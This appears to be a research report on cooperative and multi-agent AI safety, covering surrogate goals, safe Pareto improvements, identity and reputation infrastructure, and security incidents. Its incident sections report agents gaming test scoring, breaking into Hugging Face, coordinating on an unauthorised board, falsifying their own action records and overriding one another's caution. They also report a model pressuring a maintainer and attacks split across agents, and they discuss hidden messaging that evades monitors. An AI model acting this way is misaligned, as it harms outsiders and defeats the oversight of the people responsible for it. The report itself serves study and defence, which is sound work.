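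Suppose a rival demands a concession worth 20 and threatens damage worth 100, which would cost the rival 10 to inflict. The target's agent gives in 20% of the time, and the rival carries out the threat 5% of the time. The target then loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average through concessions and 0.05 × 100 = 5 through damage. The rival gains 4 and spends 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the target's agent treats the burning of 10 exactly like the real threat, only the damage changes:

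| Average per encounter | Real threat | Redirected threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss from concessions | 4 | 4 |
| Target's loss from damage | 5 | 0 |
| Rival's profit | 3.5 | 3.5 |

This works only if the rival believes that the agent really cares whether money is burned. If the rival suspects a trick, it will go back to threatening the real damage.

The rival must also lose nothing by switching. In the table it earns 3.5 either way, so it is indifferent. To give it a reason to switch, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the real one. An agent that never gave in to threats would also protect its principal, but at the rival's expense, which might prompt the rival to commit first.

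Finally, the agent must otherwise bargain as it did before. If it gave in more often, say 45% of the time, the target would lose 0.45 × 20 = 9, as much as before. If it became bolder because the threat is harmless, the rival would gain less and return to real threats. The principal may also be tempted to make bigger demands now that conflict does less harm, much as insured drivers may take less care. Others would then refuse to accept the arrangement.

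The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidate rules against this and isn't sure which is needed. Under "participation independence", an agent's demands are the same as if the other side hadn't joined the scheme. Under the stricter "foreknowledge independence", they are the same as if the agent had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60% satisfies the weaker rule, but it breaks the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known it would face a real conflict.

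Redirected threats might also become more frequent. Someone who wastes their own money is much less likely to end up in court than someone who spreads lies about a business, so a surrogate goal might attract people whom the law would otherwise have deterred. In the example, the target would be worse off if threats became more than 2.25 times as frequent as before.

### Can language models hold such a policy?

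Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They checked whether a model with a surrogate goal gave in to the harmless threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the real one.

Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) came closest to the target. A procedure with three calls to the model did nearly as well. The first call detects a harmless threat, the second rewrites it as the real threat, and the third responds with no indication that the threat was rewritten.

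A surrogate goal shouldn't affect behaviour when nobody is making a threat. For example, Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Across 1,216 situations in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by between 1% and 5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

These results are encouraging, but the models are old. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and ran the other methods on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They also had to write elaborate instructions before they had sensible behaviour to copy, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones. The agents could only give in or refuse, and they faced no live opponent. The experiment therefore shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a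 rival would believe that it does or that the policy would withstand attempts to exploit it.

The three-step procedure may be easier to make credible than the other successful method, because much of the policy is written in ordinary code that a rival could read. The rival would still need assurance that the agent actually runs this code.

### Who would adopt these methods

Unlike many cooperative schemes, a surrogate goal appeals to self-interest. The target in the example cuts its losses from 9 to 4 without the rival's consent. A company whose agents often face extortion might adopt a surrogate goal for that reason alone, if it could make the new goal public and believable.

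Schemes that both sides have to join are harder to start. Suppose A will demand half of what is at stake no matter what, and B will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but agree to fight without the device if they clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) showed that self-interested agents would choose to join certain schemes of this kind. No agent would then end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded.

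The proof assumes that the agents commit independently of each other, can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances, and don't expect the other side to punish them for taking part. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on this theory, regards these assumptions as open questions. It also thinks that one of the paper's algorithms encourages exploitation and needs changing.

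Developers could block these methods by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed the people who could approve a surrogate goal, the surviving system couldn't adopt one. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is available to ask, and expects it to add very little risk. That seems too optimistic, because a rule against changing one's own values is valuable partly because it has no exceptions, and this exception would apply exactly when no human could check how the system used it. Developers could avoid the problem by deciding on any surrogate goal themselves before deployment.

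### Would capable agents avoid conflict anyway?

A sceptic can argue that none of this needs special work. The argument has four premises:

- Conflict is wasteful, so some settlement would leave every side better off.
- Capable agents will find such a settlement and be able to make it binding.
- Agents that faithfully serve their principals will want to settle, because their principals would.
- Later AI systems will solve any remaining problems better than today's researchers can.

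Conflict is usually wasteful, though an agent that values another's suffering may not see it that way. It is much less certain that capable agents will find a settlement. Intelligence helps an agent think of possible deals, but it doesn't reveal facts the other side is hiding or undo demands that both sides have just locked in. In the 60% example, the agents can clash even if both calculate perfectly.

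Agents that are faithful to their principals can still come into conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists five causes of conflict: private information, inability to commit, mistaken signs that the other side has cheated, incompatible commitments, and a lack of interest in settling or a wish to do harm. Only the last would be a failure to align an agent with its principal. Faithful agents may even commit more aggressively if that gets their principals a better deal on average.

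The sceptic's strongest premise is the one about later AI systems. Even though the Center on Long-Term Risk researches safe Pareto improvements, it expects that advanced AI systems will probably use them without outside help. It replies that some mistakes must be prevented before smarter systems exist. Early systems, or the people running them, might make commitments that later ones can't undo. Attempts to align early systems might fail, leaving nobody with trustworthy AI assistants to ask. Developers might also build very capable systems without first building safer ones to help.

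These replies justify a modest programme to prevent irreversible mistakes, but they are a weaker reason to build particular bargaining rules into models now. The theory may still change, and a wrong rule could itself be hard to undo. The Center gives a similar warning about its own plans, that training models to avoid bad commitments might also make them delay good ones.

### What is ready to test

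Several experiments could start now and would cost little. Researchers could repeat the surrogate-goal test on current models with a live opponent, and measure how much the opponent extracts with real threats and with harmless ones. They could also have two agents play the 60% game, vary the delay before each sees the other's commitment, and check whether the agents lock in more than 20% of the time, the rate at which locking in stops being worthwhile. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer options, including when a user asks for one.

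Other questions need theoretical work first. In a dispute among three parties, a real threat against one may also affect another, and it isn't clear what harmless threat would be equivalent. The same difficulty arises if the target has options besides giving in or refusing, such as running advertisements of its own. Until someone works out what the agent should do in such cases, developers can't train or test for it. No one knows how rivals would settle on one improvement out of many, or which of the two independence rules they would insist on.

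AI systems can help with the proofs, but the Center has found current models mostly poor at the conceptual reasoning. Independent critics would help too. Oesterheld, his co-authors and the Center's staff have written most of the published work on safe Pareto improvements, so few outsiders have looked for flaws in it.

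## Security when agents deal with one another

A bargain is trustworthy only if the agents making it are. Even a perfect method of agreeing on a price won't protect the buyer or the seller if an outsider can slip instructions to the buyer's agent or impersonate the seller's.

Multi-agent security means protecting groups of agents against attacks that use their interaction or spread through it. The online shop's agents show how this differs from protecting a single model. If a customer hides an instruction in a complaint and the agent that reads complaints obeys it, one model has failed, and the shop needs a model that is harder to fool. But suppose the reading agent ignores the instruction and copies it into a summary, and the agent that pays refunds obeys it because it trusts whatever the reading agent sends. The reading agent would pass a test with malicious complaints, and nobody would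 think to run that test on the paying agent, because it never sees a complaint.

Some harm is accidental, as when the shop's agents refund the same order twice, but accidents can be hard to distinguish from attacks. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, point out that an agent with a legitimate goal may direct other agents to do something disruptive, which can cause the same damage as a planned attack. The remedy still depends on where the intention came from. Cutting off a user's access stops a human attacker, but an agent that learned to cheat in training needs different training.

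### Kinds of attack

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want multi-agent security to be its own field, and their research agenda lists about ten overlapping kinds of threat. Four are especially useful for understanding recent incidents.

Harmful instructions can spread from agent to agent, as a computer worm spreads between machines. An attacker needs to reach only one agent, and the rest may trust the message because it comes from a partner.

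Attackers can also split a task so that each part looks harmless. In a 2024 experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, two language models with different strengths produced insecure code 43% of the time when someone divided the work between them, but less than 3% of the time when either was used alone.

Impersonation means acting under another's name. Many companies let agents use the log-in of an employee or an existing service, so investigators may be unable to tell which agent did what. Better ways to identify agents could reduce this problem.

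Agents can coordinate in secret by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. In theory, some hidden messages are undetectable to anyone who only reads the text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that designers should limit the damage undetected coordination could do, instead of relying on catching it.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed a campaign in which hackers gave parts of their work to different Claude agents. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They broke into a few of these organisations, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

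Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but the public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's own investigation. It is also unclear how much the hackers gained from having several agents, because a patient person could give the same harmless-looking pieces of the attack to one model in separate conversations. Agents made splitting the attack faster and cheaper, which matters when a group wants to attack 30 targets.

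### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' capabilities by setting tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in breaking into software. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 ended up on an unauthorised message board that one agent had set up, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

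The agents were only trying to pass the test, but some of the exercises were impossible because of design mistakes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises mentioned on the message board during the attack were among those 198. The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the automatic scoring, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. They had misunderstood the scoring, which didn't include the check they were trying to beat, so the attack didn't improve their results.

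The known harm was limited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents copied private test material into a public dataset. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of a second company, Modal, and later took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) adds that the agents reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered software it later released, though Dubach notes that this doesn't prove they were unable to.

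OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them during these tests. Anderson writes that the company had disabled monitoring on purpose. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

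People also missed warnings. One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the agents' use of the board was. Repairs after the outage happened to wipe the board, but the agents had built another by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

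Much about the incident is still uncertain. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the later attack on OpenAI's systems and the question of how the behaviour arose in training. METR also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though they say these agents are often unreliable. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave METR free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report.

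### Mythos 5 in the British tests

On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a security test by pressuring its maintainer. Copies of the model had also coordinated across tests through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. Anderson, who summarises the announcement, mentions no resulting damage.

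It is unclear how deliberate the coordination was. In OpenAI's tests, unauthorised communication often started when an agent left a note for itself and another agent found it. If Mythos 5's coordination began the same way, agents may be able to find one another without a plan, as long as they can all read and write in the same place. The role of training is also unclear. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains Claude in teamwork much as OpenAI trains its agents, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

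### How the cases compare with the predictions

Anderson argues that researchers had predicted all of this. That is broadly right, but the current version of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' agenda cites work from 2026, so some of it may have been written after the events. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 list of risk factors also included emergent agency.

The prediction about split tasks was the most accurate. In the experiment behind it, the researchers combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that didn't, but the hackers needed only copies of Claude.

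Agents have coordinated secretly, as predicted, but with less sophistication than expected. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give much of their attention to messages that no reader could detect, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote to each other in odd but readable English that ordinary monitoring would have caught. This is encouraging for the near future, but it can't show that undetectable messages are rare, since nobody would have noticed them.

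The agenda also includes attacks on whoever supervises the agents, and a mild example occurred in the Hugging Face case. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries, and as far as METR could tell, these were all small tests. In the cases METR examined, the agents' aim was to fool the automatic scoring, not people.

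None of the three cases involved a harmful instruction spreading from one company's agents to another's. The cases are therefore stronger evidence for studying coordinated attacks than for studying attacks that spread through markets of unrelated agents.

The evidence is mixed on whether the number of agents mattered much in the Hugging Face attack. A sceptic could argue that it didn't, and that the attack was an ordinary containment failure that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented. METR found that the group reached some milestones that a lone agent probably could not have. For example, agents with little chance of passing ran experiments likely to ruin their own exercise so that others could learn from the result. But METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

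Messages from other agents clearly changed what some agents did. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. The second agent didn't need to impersonate anyone, because the first didn't check whether it had any authority to give permission. Of 533 agents on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

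That figure may overstate the group's influence, because agents mostly found the board while already looking for ways to cheat. Some agents also refused. OpenAI reports that a few tried to stop the others, including some that took destructive action to prevent a transfer of private data. Anderson, writing on the day OpenAI published its account, knew of no agent that had tried to stop the others.

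### How readily harmful ideas spread

Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how dangerous this kind of influence is. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied misaligned ideas that agents pass to one another in messages, and found the risk easy to reduce for now. Weckbecker and colleagues studied subliminal associations, through which text that appears harmless and unrelated can shift how the next model behaves. Anderson expects this subliminal influence to be much harder to filter out.

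The results are compatible because a filter can only remove what it detects. Suppose ten agents read each affected agent's messages, and each reader has a 20% chance of being affected. One affected agent then affects two more on average, those two affect four, and the fifth round adds 32. A filter that removes 60% of the harmful messages cuts the average from 2 to 10 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. So a mediocre filter can be enough if the harmful idea is detectable in the text. If the text looks harmless, the filter removes nothing and the average stays at 2.

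These experiments don't establish how often either kind of spread happens in real use. Anderson suspects that the reassuring result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would take hold in a real group. An experimenter has to choose which ideas to plant, while a large population of agents produces many and passes on the ones that spread most easily. Vaid's work on copied cheats showed that the circumstances also matter. A more realistic experiment would let agents come up with their own ideas over a long period and track which ones spread. Agents are now cheap enough for this, though the researchers would have to keep them well isolated.

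Misbehaviour can also appear in many agents at once without spreading between them. If thousands of agents work in the same codebase, something in it that triggers bad behaviour in one may trigger it in all of them. Filtering the agents' messages wouldn't prevent this. Anderson sees this as another reason to monitor agents with a different model, since a copy of the same model might react to the same trigger.

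### What companies pay for

Companies already spend money protecting agents from malicious text. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an industry group, ranked it the most serious threat to applications built on language models, and security firms sell defences against it. A charity has little to add, except where one agent's defence depends on how other agents behave.

AI companies guard less against risks to outsiders than against risks to their own customers. OpenAI had strong safeguards on the products its customers used and weaker ones on its internal tests. The tests harmed Hugging Face and a customer of Modal, while OpenAI's own customers lost no data. In response, OpenAI paused some training, delayed its largest planned run, and began requiring monitoring of this kind of test. It would have been under less pressure to make these changes if the attacking agents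 had come from several companies.

Attacks that cross company boundaries are also beyond any one company's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents on a shared platform with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. The further agents go from their owner's systems, the more safety depends on platforms, public infrastructure and agreements with others. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent picks up a harmful instruction from a listing and passes it to a delivery firm's agent. The buyer's provider can repair its own agent but has no right to inspect or stop the delivery firm's. No provider can monitor a large population of agents alone, and such monitoring has to cover the group's behaviour as well as each agent's.

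Companies could at least test their agents against one another's. In an essay, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found no framework that required or even enabled AI companies to do so. A Cooperative AI Foundation grant paid for the essay, so SIPRI had some reason to stress the gap, but Anderson's count of multi-agent tests in system cards supports its finding.

Incident data is perhaps the clearest case of something that companies benefit from but none wants to provide. A company that reports a failure helps its rivals avoid it, but takes on embarrassment, legal risk and the danger of revealing trade secrets. The public AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face attack contains 12 reports, including news articles and the companies' own statements. These are useful for learning what happened but not for testing whether a new defence would have worked. METR had access to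 more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 full records of agents at work, but OpenAI let it publish only 30 word-for-word passages of the agents' reasoning.

### Which tasks are cheap and useful now

The broadest attempt to rank security work covers far more than interacting agents. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, compared 68 projects, from protecting models against theft to controlling what agents may do. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated each project's importance, seven others estimated the effort it would take, and researchers counted the existing projects with the same aim. Gekker and colleagues then calculated

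cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

The last term does the job of neglectedness. If three projects are already under way, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. These are the scores that bear most directly on interacting agents, along with the project that came first for cost-effectiveness:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection of security guides and tools | 8.75 | 2.29 |
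| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Plans for responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Risk management for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Analysis of how an AI system might attack its own host | 29.13 | 0.65 |
| Rules for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |
| Organisation for sharing incident reports | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Permission systems for agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |

The list of top priorities at the start of the paper can mislead in two ways. It leaves auditing methods out of the ten most cost-effective projects, although their score puts them second. It also combines three projects under "information and incident sharing", which it ranks second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The high importance comes from a plan for governments to share intelligence with AI companies, while the high cost-effectiveness comes from writing rules for reporting incidents.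 Setting up an organisation to share the reports scored only 0.08. A funder who read only the combined entry might think all three projects were cost-effective.

Small differences in importance scores mean little. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings on a 1-to-5 scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so if one of 14 experts changes a 4 to a 5, the average rises by about 6 points. The ten highest scores lie within 12 points of one another, so two experts could reorder them by changing their ratings. Differences in cost-effectiveness are much larger. Permission systems scored higher than reporting rules for importance but only about one-twentieth as high for cost-effectiveness, a gap too large for a single vote to explain.

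A project can score low because it is difficult or because many others are already working on it, and a project that scores high can't necessarily use much funding. The collection of guides ranked first because it takes so little effort, even though it was rated the least important of the 20 projects with published scores in the paper's appendix. Once someone has built it, a second collection would be worth little.

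Some of the paper's authors would also profit from its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies, and another co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research organisation that produced it with Irregular, had independent reviewers check for bias. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) sums up the pattern fairly when it says that the cheapest work is mostly on shared tools and practices, while the most important often needs governments, new institutions or deep research.

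For interacting agents, rules for reporting incidents look like the best small investment. They scored well on both neglectedness and tractability, and companies have little reason to write them on their own. Gekker and colleagues suggest agreed categories, ways to remove sensitive details, and reports of near misses as well as actual harm. For groups of agents, a report should also record how many were involved, who they belonged to and how they communicated. OpenAI's observation in late May would have been a near miss worth reporting, and a reporting rule might also have helped it reach the right people within the company.

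Analysing how AI systems might attack the computers they run on also needs few resources, and the Hugging Face case made it urgent. Gekker and colleagues published their ranking in the same month as the attack. Such an analysis starts from assumptions about what the attacker can do, and a simple change to these would make it suitable for groups of agents. Security engineers normally assume that all the machines an attacker has taken over are working together, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest a similar worst-case assumption for agents. A company that adopted it would treat every service its agents share as a possible way for them to communicate.

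The experts gave incident response plans lower scores for importance, but OpenAI's experience suggests they may have underrated these plans. The company has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule is easy to write, though following it can mean stopping an expensive training run.

Permission systems will take longer to develop. Gekker and colleagues propose giving each agent a temporary identity with access only to what its current task requires, so an agent that goes wrong can do less damage. They warn against having one agent approve another's requests, since similar models tend to make the same mistakes, but people can't approve thousands of requests an hour either. One alternative is to prove mathematically that a system can't exceed certain limits, such as how much data an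 agent can send out. Formal verification of this kind also scored only 0.03, though AI tools may already have made it easier than the experts assumed.

The cheap tasks need more than money to succeed. A small team could draft reporting rules in a few months, but companies may not follow them if a report could be used against them in court or sharing information with rivals might break competition law. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for companies that report in good faith, which only governments can provide.

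## Identity, reputation and other shared infrastructure

A permission system protects the company that runs it. When the bicycle's buyer and seller use agents from different companies, neither company can issue identities, keep records or settle disputes for both sides. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared tools that could. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and protocols, external to the agents, that shape how they deal with one another and with the rest of the world. The paper compares this infrastructure to roads. Traffic lights and speed cameras affect everyone who drives past, whereas driving lessons change one driver.

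Five kinds of infrastructure matter most when agents deal with strangers:

- Identities: An agent ID is a unique label for one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. Identity binding links the agent to a person or company. The link need not be public, as long as a court, for example, can find out who is responsible.
- Proofs of attributes: A certificate confirms a fact about an agent, such as that a person reviews its payments. With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, the buyer's agent could show that it has at least $100 to spend without revealing how much more it has.
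- Reputation records: The buyer's agent can check how the seller's agent behaved in earlier sales.
- Contracts: A program can hold the buyer's money until a courier confirms delivery.
- Dispute settlement: If the bicycle arrives with a cracked frame, someone has to decide who is at fault and perhaps reverse the payment. Chan and colleagues call tools for undoing an agent's actions "rollbacks".

### Agents that can be copied, altered or deleted

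Reputations and contracts work for people partly because a person has one body, changes slowly and can't easily vanish to avoid a fine, none of which is true of AI agents.

A seller could build up a record of 50 honest sales with one agent and then run a thousand copies under the same name. The record is also evidence only about the model that earned it. If the seller's company replaces that model, it isn't obvious whether the record should carry over. If it does carry over, a swindler can earn trust with an honest model and then switch to a dishonest one. If it doesn't, companies may put off security updates to protect their records.

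Penalties for an AI agent's misconduct have to reach the person or company behind it. Punishing the agent achieves little, because its owner can delete it and start another, and a buyer can't sue it, because AI agents aren't legal persons. In a law review article, Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of keeping human representatives honest (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may fail with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He concludes that governing them will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

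Blockchains, which are shared records that nobody can secretly change, solve only part of the problem. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* points out that a blockchain can prove that a particular cryptographic key signed a transaction, but not which person or company holds the key. The point is correct, although the association sells dispute resolution and so gains if people accept that technology alone isn't enough.

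### When a new identity is cheaper than a good name

Suppose a seller's agent can gain 10 by cheating once. If it stays honest, its good name earns it an extra 1 in every later round. Its discount factor is 0.95, so a gain of 1 in the next round is worth 0.95 now. The future value of the good name is

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19

If buyers discover every cheat and then stop trusting the selling agent, cheating gains the agent 10 and loses it 19, so it does better by staying honest. But if the agent can buy a new identity for 2, and buyers trust that identity just as much, it can cheat, switch identities and come out 8 ahead. Cheating is unprofitable only if a new trusted identity costs at least 10, the gain from cheating once.

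Buyers could make starting again more expensive by distrusting newcomers. If a new identity earns nothing extra for its first 11 rounds, replacing a lost name costs 2 plus about 8.2 in lost earnings, which is just enough to deter cheating. But honest newcomers bear the same cost. A cheat can also avoid the wait by running a second agent under another name and having it complete its 11 rounds while the first is still earning.

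A deposit is harder to get around. If an agent must deposit 8 for each identity and forfeits it for cheating, cheating costs 2 + 8 = 10, which cancels the gain. An honest agent keeps its deposit and loses only the use of the money, which costs 0.4 a round at this discount factor. But if buyers can prove only half of all cheating, the deposit has to be 18, and tying up that much costs 0.9 a round, nearly everything the agent earns from its good name. A deposit therefore works well only where cheating is easy to prove.

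Binding identities to real people should do the most to make new identities hard to get, because a person can't easily become someone else. It would also make it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. Binding isn't foolproof, though, since criminals can steal identities.

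### Which tools language models use well

Tewolde and his co-authors proved that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each, in principle, sustain any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium. Their CoopEval experiment tested whether language models cooperate when given these mechanisms. It used the same six models and games throughout and changed only the mechanism, over more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating.

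| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's earlier partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, showing only the partner's own recent record | 0.321 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 |
| A mediator that can decide for the agents | 0.695 |
| Contracts that make payments depend on what each agent does | 0.801 |

Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because they state the consequences of each action, while an agent has to interpret a reputation record and guess what behavior it predicts. Giving agents more history made their results worse. He warns that the experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that the agents had no way to agree on how to judge a record. A better reputation system might therefore score much higher.

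The experiment also makes contracts look easier to enforce than they are. The simulation tracks what every agent did and can move the money automatically, whereas in the bicycle sale somebody has to find out whether the frame cracked before or after delivery. The comparison doesn't include agents that can easily create new identities, which would probably make reputation work even less well.

Tewolde simulated what happens when more successful models become more common. Scores rose above 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.021 without any mechanism. If companies copy whichever agents earn the most, cooperation could therefore spread under good rules and disappear without them.

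Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents AI companies publish about new models. A card would list what a mechanism requires and guarantees, how it performed in tests and what went wrong. Cards would take little effort to write and would let marketplace designers compare options, provided the tests also measured harm to outsiders, such as a cartel's customers.

### Repairing the protocols already in use

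In their 2026 joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners favour strengthening existing protocols such as A2A over replacing them. They want researchers to attack these protocols in realistic conditions and add what is missing, such as ways to update or withdraw an agent's identity after someone has copied, altered or merged the agent, and orderly ways to end an agreement that has broken down. They won't fund proposals that apply human reputation systems or blockchain identities to agents without dealing with copying and machine speed.

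This approach has the shortest path to use, because companies have already adopted the protocols. Most of the repairs have yet to be made, since the call is recent. The organisations that maintain a protocol would have to accept each repair, and the companies that use it would then have to install it.

A fix can still take many years to spread. The internet's networks use a system called the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another where to send traffic, and any network can claim to have a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt a version that can verify such claims. A weakness in A2A may also be easier to find than to fix everywhere the protocol is used.

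### Contracts without an intermediary

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme aims to let agents make contracts directly with each other. ARIA worries that if two agents can deal only through a platform that controls identities, rules and fees, the platform's owner will be able to see everything they do. ARIA wants to replace such platforms with cryptography and secure hardware. For example, a lender could check a borrower's financial history and then prove that it had deleted the data.

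ARIA divides the work into four steps. An agent finds out what its user wants to protect, negotiates common terms with the other agent, chooses or designs a secure procedure for carrying out those terms, and gives its user a report they can check. Secure hardware is already practical for some of these steps, but its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Cryptography is still too slow or costly for many uses. Neither can establish physical facts, such as the condition of a bicycle frame, without a reliable source of information.

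The programme was still at an early stage in late 2026. ARIA expected the technology to start at levels 3 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly from first experiments to tests in a realistic setting. It is aiming for level 7, a prototype that works in real conditions. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one of the short exploratory projects ARIA has funded, which studied whether language-model agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own rules. ARIA says the programme's main testing ground, a small economy in which agents will run real businesses while other teams look for weaknesses, is due to open in early 2027.

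Both sides of a contract need compatible tools, so AI companies would have to build them into their agents. ARIA plans separate funding to encourage adoption and wants to bring in industrial partners once early results look promising.

ARIA's nearly £50 million will do less to address the safety problem than the amount suggests. ARIA tells applicants that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals focused too much on safety will be at a disadvantage. In February 2026 it also removed game theory for AI from the programme's core research areas, so research on which agreement agents should reach will probably still lack money.

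The programme's emphasis on privacy could also make oversight harder. ARIA's list of new abilities agents could use includes concealing the true nature of their dealings from oversight. This could protect a patient's medical records, but it would be just as useful for hiding a cartel's dealings.

### Markets with walls

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose much more central control in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They are concerned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first emerge from a network of specialised agents, none of which has such broad abilities alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". It might go unnoticed at first, because developers test agents one at a time.

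Under this proposal, agents would trade in a market separated from the open internet, with monitored gateways for anything going in or out. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need an identity bound to its legal owner. A tamper-proof record would log every transaction. Agents that broke trust would quickly lose access, and those doing risky work would put down a deposit like the one in the example above. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumped. These market rules are one of four layers of defence, along with minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole market, and outside regulation.

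A market is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every channel to the outside also lets harm escape. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. People could approve the important actions, but a capable group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people approving them. Tomašev and colleagues would also let an AI judge decide whether an agent had fulfilled a contract too complex for ordinary software to check. If the judge runs on a model similar to the traders', it may miss the same faults they do, as Kohli's results on shared errors suggest.

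This is still only a design for a future network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues say researchers first need to build and compare prototypes, starting with narrow, well-controlled uses. The design also needs wider adoption than either of the other approaches. A market's operator can impose rules on the agents inside, but can't stop two agents from trading elsewhere. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay more for certified agents, which seems plausible for a hospital but less so for someone buying a used bicycle.

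### Who would have to act

Technology can help show whose agent caused harm, but laws or contracts have to determine who pays. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) introduces a governance memo from a workshop with the Brookings Institution. The memo recommends standard agent IDs, model registries, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability rules and insurance. The foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) announced a seminar for the following week on which organisations should carry out each measure, so responsibility for them was still unsettled.

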